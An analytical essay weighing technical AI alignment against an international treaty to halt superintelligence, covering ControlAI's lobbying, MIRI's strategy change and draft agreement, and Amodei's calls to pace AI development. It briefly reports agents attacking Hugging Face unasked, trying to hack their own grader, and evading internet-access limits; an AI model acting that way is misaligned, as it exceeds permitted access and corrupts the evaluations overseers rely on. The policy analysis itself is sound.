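In February 2026 Gabriel Alfour made a much harsher accusation. At ControlAI, a group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, he started a campaign to tell lawmakers directly about the risk of extinction. He says policy experts had warned him that politicians could not hear about such things. In little more than a year, his group briefed over 150 British lawmakers, 112 of whom supported its campaign. The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026, one on extinction risk and one on a possible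 international moratorium.

Alfour thinks the AI safety community has spent a decade finding reasons not to do this. Investors who worry about extinction can put money into Anthropic. Engineers can join a company's safety department or, if they dislike the conflict of interest, an organization that tests models. Policy specialists can join think tanks that almost never mention extinction to politicians, and philanthropists can fund any of these. He says each choice is defensible, but together they form a pattern of avoidance. He calls the cause "the Spectre", a mixture of fear, a taste for overly clever plans, enthusiasm for building AGI, and the self-interest of people with ties to AI companies.

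One commenter asked for better evidence. He counted only 35 members of the House of Commons, about 5 percent of its 650 seats, among the 112 supporters. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish assemblies. The statement calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which is much less than a halt. The commenter looked up five of the 35 and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. He suspected that any statement critical of AI could get about as much support there, because a motion about chatbots had attracted 33 signatures from the Commons.

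The commenter was willing to believe that the campaign was useful. But Alfour was accusing people in other jobs of something close to moral corruption, and the commenter thought he therefore had to show that his approach clearly worked better than theirs. Alfour replied that he had only meant to show that the experts were wrong about what politicians would listen to, and that people had been avoiding the subject.

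His evidence supports the first of these claims fairly well. If experts did say that lawmakers would refuse to discuss extinction, the 112 supporters are good evidence that they were wrong. They are much weaker evidence about feasibility because, as another commenter pointed out, signing a statement is far easier than passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money.

The claim about avoidance is harder to test. Alfour treats even reasonable alternatives as products of the Spectre, so he cannot distinguish a researcher who chooses evaluations for good reasons from one who chooses them out of cowardice. One reader explained his own reluctance to campaign differently. He found the arguments for disaster quite convincing, but so many people thought them crazy that he worried he had lost his sense of proportion. He also feared the government control over computing that a ban might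 require. His reluctance did not come from being paid by an AI company.

### What a motive can tell us

A motive is a reason to trust someone's opinion less, but it does not refute their argument. Suppose an unbiased expert would call alignment tractable 80 percent of the time if it is and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. A listener who starts at 50 percent and hears such an expert call it tractable should move to 80 percent. Now suppose that half of all experts would say so regardless, because their jobs depend on it, and that the listener can't tell which half. The listener would hear this verdict 90 percent of the time if alignment is tractable and 60 percent of the time if it isn't, so the new estimate should be

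0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 percent.

This discount applies to opinions given without an argument. Aschenbrenner argues that rivals would break a treaty because a small lead is decisive. Readers can check that reasoning themselves, and his career doesn't affect whether it is valid.

Treaty advocates' judgments should be discounted for self-interest too, though their incentives don't make their arguments wrong either. Alfour's campaign depends on donors, and his essay criticizing other organizations also says that his own methods can grow with more money. Governance researchers have better career prospects if governments seem able to govern AI. Campaigners can also gain respect from people who share their alarm.

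### Telling bias from knowledge

Li could separate knowledge from bias because later citations gave her an independent measure of quality. Nobody has such a measure for the alignment of superintelligence or for a worldwide halt, but researchers could look for bias in smaller predictions that can be checked within a year or two. They could ask engineers, lawyers and diplomats how likely it is that a new training method will halve a certain kind of misbehavior in the next generation of models, and how likely it is that the companies in the White House accord will meet their next deadline. It would be good evidence of bias if the engineers were consistently too optimistic about the methods and too pessimistic about the companies. If their forecasts were about as accurate on both, their doubts about larger agreements would deserve more respect.

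To study pay and selection, a survey would have to follow the same people for several years and record how feasible they thought coordination and alignment were before and after they changed jobs. If AI companies attract optimists, new employees should already be optimistic when they apply. If the job changes them, their estimates should rise after they join. That rise could also come from seeing better evidence inside the company, so the survey would need to follow people who leave as well. People who had learned something should mostly keep their belief, whereas a belief that came from the salary might fade.

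Boudreau's method could help test whether reviewers' disciplines affect these judgments. A funder could randomly assign short, anonymous proposals in the same format to reviewers from machine learning, law and diplomacy. Some proposals would be for aligning models and others for detecting hidden training runs. The results would show whether reviewers from one background consistently gave one kind of proposal lower odds of success. They wouldn't show which group was right, but the funder could later compare the reviewers' predictions with what the funded projects achieved.

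## Did researchers who gave up on alignment hold treaties to the same standard?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, is one of the few groups that have pursued both technical alignment and international coordination. It worked on alignment for about twenty years, then began campaigning for an international halt. It publicly explained the change, so readers can see how it judged each approach before and after.

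### Why MIRI changed course

In an account of its history, MIRI (2024) writes that its founders hoped in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From about 2006 it spent several years building communities of people interested in extinction risks. In 2013 it took up "agent foundations", mathematical work on how an ideal reasoner would think and choose, and in 2017 it began to pursue research that involved more engineering.

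In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI scaled back its alignment research over the following year. In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that survival was "unattainable". He published the post on April Fool's Day but seems to have meant it. MIRI moved into policy and public communication in 2023 and announced the new strategy in January 2024. The strategy's first objective was to get the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. MIRI kept some alignment research, at a lower priority.

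MIRI acknowledges in the announcement that the difficulties of enacting and enforcing such an agreement are so obvious that, until recently, it had "much more hope" in a solution through alignment, "in spite of how little relevant technical progress has been made to date". This is close to Grace's complaint, because MIRI let obvious obstacles put it off treaties but kept more hope in alignment despite years of slow progress. Its old view could still have been consistent if it had compared the two sets of obstacles and found the political ones larger, but it doesn't describe such a comparison.

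MIRI gave two reasons for changing its mind. It had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. It also had more hope that persuasion could work, because its own attempts had gone better than expected. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME* was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a Senate forum that year, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, began by asking attendees how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

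The second reason is good evidence that politicians will listen, but listening doesn't require them to give anything up. MIRI thinks most alignment researchers work on problems that avoid the core difficulty. It could make the same criticism of a friendly hearing in Washington, because the core difficulty of a treaty is getting rivals to make sacrifices.

MIRI's research manager, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed with the new strategy in a footnote. She accepted a short-term push on policy but thought MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run was research, especially technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. She expected more from influencing decision makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for major regulation within one to three years. Nearly three years later, no government has agreed to a halt, so her caution about timing looks justified.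 She was arguing about what MIRI's next hire could achieve, while MIRI had mostly been comparing the chances of whole plans. She didn't predict that alignment would succeed.

Money doesn't obviously explain MIRI's switch from alignment research to policy work. At the end of 2024, MIRI said it didn't know how many of the funders of its alignment research would also support policy work, though it thought the new case might be easier to explain to donors.

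### The halt that MIRI drafted

In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a full draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would at first make up its executive council, and each could veto any decision. A technical body would coordinate inspections, but both governments would also use their own intelligence services to check compliance.

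Under Article IV, members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. That limit is a tenth of the ceiling other proposals often cite, and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site before it could start. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the computation used in training.

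Article V deals with chips. It covers any group with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, members would have to move every such group into declared sites that inspectors can visit, and give the technical body a register of the chips. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. At full speed, 16 H100s do about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so an unmonitored group of that size would reach the 10²² threshold in

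10²² / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or about a week, and the banned level in about two years.

Other articles would put chip factories under monitoring, let members request inspections at short notice and protect whistleblowers. The most controversial part is Article VIII, which restricts research on better training methods and more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for ten years, an ability that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁹, or about five hours' work for a single H100. Limits on computing power alone would therefore fail during a long halt.

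They think the research restrictions are enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them. The Soviet germ weapons program, which employed about as many people, gives some reason for doubt, though inspectors had no right to question its staff.

If a country or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, launch narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, and the others could use that time to make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

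The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues say a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Possible conditions for ending the halt include an alignment field with a record of solving problems over many years, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and a single development project under worldwide monitoring. They leave the details open. They believe the plan would work technically if governments adopted it today, but acknowledge that governments don't yet have the will.

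They suggest reaching it in stages, starting with promises not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and with direct channels between officials. The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps, but it commits neither country to the later ones.

### Only a ban that works everywhere

Yudkowsky made his own case for a ban on April 13, 2026, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. In much of the essay, he argues that smaller measures would fail and that a ban therefore has to work everywhere. Campaigners who stop one coal plant make the planet a little less warm, but he thinks shutting down 5 percent of AI research would only make everyone die slightly later, not save 5 percent of humanity. A company would replace any chief executive who tried to stop, and if one country banned large data centers, a superintelligence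 built elsewhere could still kill that country's citizens.

Yudkowsky counts a partially successful treaty as a failure, as he does with alignment. He is more lenient about whether governments can achieve full success, and relies heavily on the precedent of nuclear weapons. He says some people in the 1940s and 1950s wrongly thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting the bomb. He concludes that it can be done, "not easily, not trivially". He also says nobody is sure enough that a ban would require tyranny to justify giving up and dying.

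The precedent is weaker than his plan requires, because the nuclear regime only slowed the spread of weapons. Scher and colleagues note in their draft that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all got the bomb despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they consider a single superintelligence built outside an agreement as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. By that measure, a superintelligence treaty with the same record would have failed four times. They add that precedents can show a measure is practical, but not that it will be effective.

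Yudkowsky's other argument, that nobody has proved a ban impossible, also applies to alignment. A reader made this point in response to MIRI's 2024 announcement, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had developed original approaches to alignment and that many of them shared the same assumptions. A field can look hopeless because everyone in it starts from the same mistake. Physicists in the late 1800s, for example, spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they thought carried light, until Einstein showed that they didn't need it.

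Yudkowsky has a reason to treat alignment and treaties differently. He says engineers usually learn by trial and error, but may not get another attempt after building a superintelligence they cannot control. Inspectors might have more chances, since they could discover a secret data center during construction and stop the project. This advantage of a treaty would shrink if better algorithms allowed a dangerous project to fit into a small building.

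Andrea Miotti, the founder and head of ControlAI, which has briefed British lawmakers on extinction risk, can more easily be accused of holding alignment to a stricter standard than treaties. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) dismisses alignment because there is "no technical solution in sight" and because AI is becoming more capable much faster than researchers are learning to control it. He admits that there is little appetite in Washington for international cooperation and calls an agreement "a tall order", but he doesn't treat this as a reason to give up on a treaty. He answers that people were just as doubtful about nuclear nonproliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

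That answer relies on an earlier success to excuse the treaty's poor current prospects. A defender of alignment could likewise point to any technical problem that looked hopeless before it was solved. The example is also doubtful, because nine countries have nuclear weapons, and fear of retaliation may explain their restraint better than nonproliferation does. Miotti does give one reason to favor coordination, which is that even if a brilliant scientist solved alignment, somebody would still have to stop other companies from building superintelligence without the solution.

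### What reviewers found unproven

Yudkowsky and Soares made their fullest argument in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A reviewer in The Argument (*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*) agreed with about half of it. According to the reviewer, one of the book's main premises is that all existing plans to prevent extinction are doomed. The reviewer was unsure, both before and after reading it, whether anyone could shape an AI's wants well enough. The reviewer was also not optimistic that the world would accept a ban without proof that superintelligence is possible, near and uncontrollable. Someone with these doubts could reasonably call both alignment and a ban uncertain, but Yudkowsky and Soares call alignment doomed and put their hopes in a ban.

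In his Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus (2025) examines one of the book's arguments against using AI to speed up alignment research. He reports that Yudkowsky and Soares claim in their online supplement that people "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions to alignment are right. Kraus calls this rather bold, and finds it hard to rule out that near-future AI systems will be capable enough to offer useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill anyone.

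He also suggests that job losses, scams or terrorist attacks involving AI might alarm the public before superintelligence arrives, and notes that the supplement downplays this by saying that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". If that is true, a treaty is less likely too, because MIRI names an alarming crisis or near miss as one of the things that might prompt governments to act. A different team at MIRI wrote the draft agreement, so nobody has necessarily contradicted themselves, but estimates of the treaty's chances and of the danger should assume the same view of how people respond to disasters.

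The clearest sign of unequal standards is in the draft itself. Scher and colleagues say that having AI systems do alignment research might work if companies had a detailed plan and were much more careful. They reject it as an irresponsible gamble because nobody should be "very confident" that it will succeed. Yet they say it is hard to predict how successful their own measures against cheating will be.

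Most of this difference is reasonable, because a plan that does more harm when it fails needs better odds of success. A company that builds superintelligence with an alignment method that fails may kill everyone, whereas governments that fail to agree on a treaty will usually just be back in the race. But this doesn't justify a stricter standard for alignment *research*, which the world will need if there is no treaty.

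In a less pessimistic version of the argument, Scher and colleagues say that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a halt. In a comment under *A Reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the philosopher William MacAskill replied that the book doesn't argue from a 10 percent risk. He knew of nobody who believed both that the risk was 10 percent and that only a worldwide moratorium could reduce it. He thought the book came closer than he did to relying on a single measure, since he wants to try many at once. In a comment on the same post on another forum, he added that readers might decide that a ban lasting decades "will never happen" and give up on AI risk altogether.

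MacAskill's objection shows how much the case for a treaty depends on the odds of solving alignment. If the risk is 10 percent, things go well 90 percent of the time without a treaty. Extinction is so bad that a halt could still be justified, but MIRI could no longer say that every alternative was less likely to succeed. One defender of MIRI's strategy conceded that without the premise that alignment won't arrive in time, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

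### How would the halt end?

In *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander summarizes the book's proposal as a ban on AI capabilities research, to be lifted only in "some distant future" when things look better. Some people who want strong government control of AI have objected that the draft agreement has no real plan for ending the halt.

The objectors favor a rival plan in which governments would slow AI development and control it jointly but let it continue, so that researchers could use more capable systems for safety work. One of them said that an international regime of this kind had often broken down in war games. He feared that a thirty-year halt would give countries many chances to pull out. He also thought that the research restrictions would slow alignment work, which needs capable models to study.

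A defender of the draft answered that it creates a body with the power to relax the rules, and that this body will know better than anyone does now when to do so. Manheim gives the same defense for starting talks without a final text, and it is reasonable in both cases. But it leaves a problem for MIRI in particular, because the draft would allow the halt to end when experts agree that alignment methods work. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people can't tell which solutions are correct, no such agreement could be trusted.

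MIRI explains in a footnote that Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They think it should first enhance human intelligence, for instance by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Others at MIRI have more hope for ordinary research. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the treaty is therefore the first step of a longer plan, and the later steps depend on a technology that nobody has developed.

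### Ranking plans by their odds

MIRI wrote in 2024 that policy efforts, its new strategy, "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. This standard is consistent, because choosing the best of several bad options doesn't require showing that it is good, and by the same rule MIRI would return to alignment if the odds reversed.

But a fair ranking has to count every step of both plans. Suppose governments have a 5 percent chance of agreeing to a halt in time, the halt has a 50 percent chance of lasting long enough, and researchers then have a 60 percent chance of solving alignment. The whole plan succeeds with probability

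0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.5 percent.

The treaty is a better option than alignment research without a halt only for someone who gives that research less than a 1.5 percent chance of success. If alignment has a 10 percent chance, the treaty is better only if governments have more than about a one in three chance of agreeing to it. These numbers are invented, and they understate the treaty's value in one respect, because a halt that collapsed after thirty years would still have given everyone thirty more years.

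The rule also doesn't settle how to spend additional money, which Thiergart's dissent was partly about. MIRI did have some evidence on this question, since the response to its article and interviews suggested that a small group could change the public conversation.

MIRI estimated the odds of solving alignment and the odds of getting a treaty in different ways. Its low opinion of alignment came from two decades of work, including a large project of its own that failed, and it counted only progress on what it considers the core of the problem. Its opinion of treaties came from historical precedents and a year of encouraging reactions. It knew the obstacles to a treaty in much less detail than the obstacles to alignment. One person who worked on the treaty draft told a commenter that the team had no particular expertise in withdrawal terms and little confidence in the ones it had chosen.

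MIRI may still have ranked the plans correctly. Its pessimism about alignment may be right, and it has never been very hopeful about treaties. But about three years after MIRI began its research push in 2017, Soares wrote that the push had largely failed. MIRI's policy work began in 2023 and has now gone on for as long. In its 2024 announcement, MIRI set no date or result by which it would judge that work a failure.

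## Why did people inside AI companies start asking for coordination in 2026?

MIRI turned to treaties after it lost hope in alignment. In 2026, people who were still hopeful about alignment began asking for coordination too, including some who were building the most capable AI systems. The clearest case is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January that nobody could substantially slow AI down and in September that the industry had to slow down.

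### What Amodei thought in January

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that if one company didn't use it, others would do so nearly as fast. He also thought that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, because the technology was so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement. He saw a path only to "a slight moderation", in which democracies would deny autocracies advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, then use some of the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. He had earlier told ChinaTalk that the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down was "absolutely correct".

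He was more hopeful about the technical side, where he thought the odds of overcoming AI's risks were good and research on understanding and steering models had a good chance of succeeding in time. He rejected the claim that training will inevitably make powerful systems seek power, because it "mistakes a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. But his own claim that authoritarian countries would never stop also rests on a conceptual argument about incentives. One reader of the essay said the difficulty of enforcing a slowdown seemed about as hard to predict as the difficulty of avoiding misalignment.

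Amodei had some experience to support his pessimism. Anthropic had lobbied for chip export controls and modest regulation, and American policymakers had largely rejected both, so he could reasonably doubt that they would accept more demanding measures. Their rejection was good evidence about Washington, but little evidence of how Beijing would respond to a serious offer. He also wrote that stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" might eventually justify much stronger action, but he did not say what evidence would convince him that such action was feasible.

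### The employees' letter

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the first signers came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The programmer Simon Willison later put the number of signers at 1,324. They included Amodei, his Anthropic colleague Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had led OpenAI's disbanded alignment team and now runs his own company.

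They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they argued no single company or country could slow down alone, but did not ask for a stop or a pause. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* also notes that they wanted to prepare for future coordination, not change the pace immediately.

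The signers could ask for coordination without believing it would succeed. Fortune (2026) quotes their statement that the world "lacks" the tools to pace AI progress. They treated this as a reason to start building the tools, though it is commonly cited as a reason to dismiss a slowdown. Alignment researchers likewise treat the lack of a solution as a reason to do research.

Pachocki wanted both international coordination and technical alignment. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and that governments would make international coordination a top priority. Willison (2026) quotes him on the best argument for speed, that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI. Pachocki accepted that argument but called racing ahead at all costs absurd.

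### What Amodei proposed in September

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to, and they also tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

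He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, so the evaluators could check whether the company was keeping its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He wrote that companies could attempt the steps in a different order, and that pacing "does not mean halting" training or technical progress.

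The third step could take several forms. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and Amodei's model for this was SALT, the American and Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles. The article objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can see from outside whether a data center is training an AI model's successor or answering users' questions. It adds that the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because the parties could not detect them from a distance.

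Placing outside evaluators inside companies could help with this problem, though China would have to admit them too. Amodei calls these evaluators the key to checking any promise to slow down.

### Why didn't the company heads just agree?

In April, Grace had asked why Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Amodei, who all warned that AI was very dangerous, could not arrange a pause themselves. She doubted that such powerful people, if they agreed they wanted one, would be unable to win over the others they needed or to work out how to police the deal. She admitted that they would need China's leader, but asked whether the problem was that none of them had his phone number. She didn't think they were bringing their "A game", even though one of them is a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation.

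Five months later, Amodei's essay gave her question a partial test. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support soon after the essay was published, and that Altman promised OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. So all four people Grace had named now publicly favored slowing down in some form, which should have surprised anyone who had thought such agreement impossible.

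But Amodei had distinguished pacing from halting, and a full pause was only the most ambitious of the agreements with China that he considered. So the companies had not decided on the joint pause that Grace imagined. Antitrust law was also an obstacle, because it generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and companies that slow down together might look like a cartel. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reported that people in AI companies worried about this even before the summer's incidents. Lawfare described a coordinated pause as the most acute form of the problem. Governments can remove this obstacle, so it is a reason to ask them to change the law rather than to think coordination impossible.

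Coordination also required other people to agree. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, since Meta had delayed its own model over safety and security concerns. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and keep it out of global governance. Two weeks later, the American and Chinese governments still agreed to hold talks on AI.

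### Pausing alone

Some companies slowed down in 2026, but separately. For two weeks, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In September it paused more of its work after an agent got around limits on internet access. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

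On November 30, Amodei announced a longer delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the expensive early stage in which a model learns from a huge dataset. Amodei said Anthropic wanted higher safety standards first and was not responding to an incident. Dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to making them safer, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei said they would recover some of the lost time.

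These pauses differ from coordination in how long they can delay dangerous systems. Suppose a company is eight weeks ahead of its nearest rival and stops for six weeks. Its lead falls to two weeks. If it stops for another six, the rival overtakes it and ends up four weeks ahead. A leader acting alone can therefore delay dangerous systems by at most the length of its lead, here eight weeks. If both companies stop for twelve weeks, the delay is twelve weeks and the leader is still eight weeks ahead.

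Unilateral pauses show that companies will give up some time for safety, which is evidence for both coordination and alignment, since alignment research needs that time too. They do not show that a company would give up its lead. According to Lawfare, a market-leading developer has gone a little further, stating that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if its closest rivals verifiably did the same. OpenAI's charter contains an older promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Both depend on somebody deciding that the conditions have been met.

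### What had changed?

Amodei says he changed his mind mainly because of the danger. Faster progress left less time to prepare, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that companies could lose control of their agents. The attack was also evidence about alignment, since he expected the same level of misalignment to do much more harm in a more capable swarm of agents. In their letter, the employees also raised concerns about competition and AI that automates AI research.

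Another of Amodei's reasons is that alignment researchers could now make better use of extra time. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would not have known what to do with it. The models were so limited that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, people who expect alignment research to succeed have more reason to want coordination, because a slowdown would be more valuable.

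Neither of the two things he says convinced him is evidence that rivals will cooperate. Greater danger makes a slowdown more desirable, but it makes one more feasible only if the people in charge notice the danger, and Trump's response suggests that Trump had not. Some relevant evidence came from the summer, when, Fortune reports, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks and American officials' concerns delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. This showed that a government could restrain its own companies quickly, but the restrictions applied to products, not training, and the American government had no such power over China.

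Amodei seems to have lowered the standard of proof for attempting coordination. In January he could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to stop. In September he wanted governments to try "to the extent this is possible", even though some steps might be much harder than others. Researchers already apply this standard to alignment projects. Amodei doesn't describe this as a change of standard, and he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He asks instead for laws that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, limit recursive self-improvement and pace the most advanced development.

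thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, tries to separate feasibility from desirability by asking Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If he would, his objection is about cooperation, and better verification could weaken it. If he would not, more evidence that countries can cooperate should not change his mind.

### Does slowing down suit the companies asking for it?

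Skeptics think the requests demand little of the companies and may even profit them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Elsewhere he remarks that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the sale. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush new competitors that could not afford to comply. Decades ago, the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit.

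The example of the two companies supports this suspicion, because a joint pause preserves the leader's advantage. The promised oversight may also be weaker than it sounds. Amodei uses bank supervisors as a precedent, but Karpf notes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that they can rely on serious government penalties. By December, thezvi was reporting that evaluators had not received the full employee-like access companies had promised.

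Some evidence also counts against the cynical view. Anthropic went public on November 19, raising $81.3 billion, and announced its six-week delay eleven days later, when it no longer needed to impress buyers in that sale. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws than the federal government in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. A company that wanted regulation mainly for protection would probably ask for the opposite. He had also told the Senate in 2023 that AI models needed testing and auditing. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, Robert O'Callahan (2026) says he signed the employees' letter because he agreed with it, and that he believes everyone he knows who signed was sincere. He can speak only for people he knows, but employees of Anthropic's rivals also signed, and they would have little reason to protect its market share.

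Amodei could sincerely want a slowdown and still benefit from one. If the skeptics are right that a slowdown suits the leading companies, those companies also have a reason to keep any agreement they make, which makes coordination among them more feasible. Winning over those who are behind would be harder, since in the race model by Roussel and colleagues they must fear catastrophe more than the leaders do before they will join a pause. Amodei also wants to tighten the chip controls that keep China behind, but The New Indian Express objects that having fewer chips would not make a trailing rival more willing to pause. By the newspaper's count, Amodei devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing information with Beijing about AI incidents.

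## What would a fair comparison of the two routes require?

Amodei calls a pause infeasible, and MIRI calls a technical solution unlikely to arrive in time. Both could be right. Amodei is judging what governments will accept, while MIRI is judging what researchers can discover, so comparing their conclusions doesn't show which route is better or whether either of them has been consistent. A fair comparison would require estimating the same thing for both routes.

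### Asking the same question about both routes

Neither route is complete without some of the other, so the fairest way to compare them is to estimate how much each would raise the probability of an outcome both aim at, such as people keeping control of AI until 2040.

Unless both routes are judged by the same outcome, people tend to set an easier target for the one they favor. An alignment researcher may call alignment a success if next year's models behave well, but call a treaty a success only if every country stops development for good. Treaty supporters can make a similar mistake by counting extra benefits only for the treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also help with mass unemployment, geopolitical instability and the misuse of AI. Those may be good reasons to want a halt, but they don't make it more likely to prevent a takeover. A comparison that counts them should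 also count the diseases that aligned AI might cure.

A fair comparison would also give both routes the same deadline. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected AGI, under a demanding definition, in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The study comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 may feel that alignment researchers have plenty of time. If the same person says AGI is three years away when discussing treaties, they are giving alignment 21 more years than coordination.

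A short deadline lowers the odds of finishing, but it also raises the value of starting now if extra work has diminishing returns. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), an Oxford research group, noted that when the world needs a solution early, people will have done less work on it by then. An additional year of work is then worth more. This applies to drafting inspection rules as much as to running experiments.

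A fair comparison also needs the same added effort on each side. It is unfair to compare a thousand more engineers with one more diplomat, or an extra dollar for alignment with the entire task of stopping AI. Cotton-Barratt, whose work on this kind of estimate comes up below, adds that the effect of extra work is the difference between what happens with it and what would happen without it. If AI companies would pay for an alignment method anyway, a donor who pays for it first has only brought it forward. Likewise, a campaigner whose law would have passed a year later has only brought it forward by a year.

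A fair comparison would count partial success on both routes. Suppose governments have a 5 percent chance of agreeing to a lasting halt and a further 20 percent chance of agreeing to something that delays dangerous systems by two years. A skeptic who quotes only the 5 percent ignores the more likely way coordination could help. Yudkowsky can ignore the 20 percent without being inconsistent, because he counts partial success as failure on both routes.

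A fair comparison would estimate the chance that coordination or alignment research succeeds separately from the harm each could cause. People often mix the two. Suppose a campaign has a 20 percent chance of winning a useful agreement and a 20 percent chance of provoking a backlash. A critic who lowers the first figure to 5 percent because the campaign could backfire, and then lists the backlash as a further reason not to try, has counted the backlash twice.

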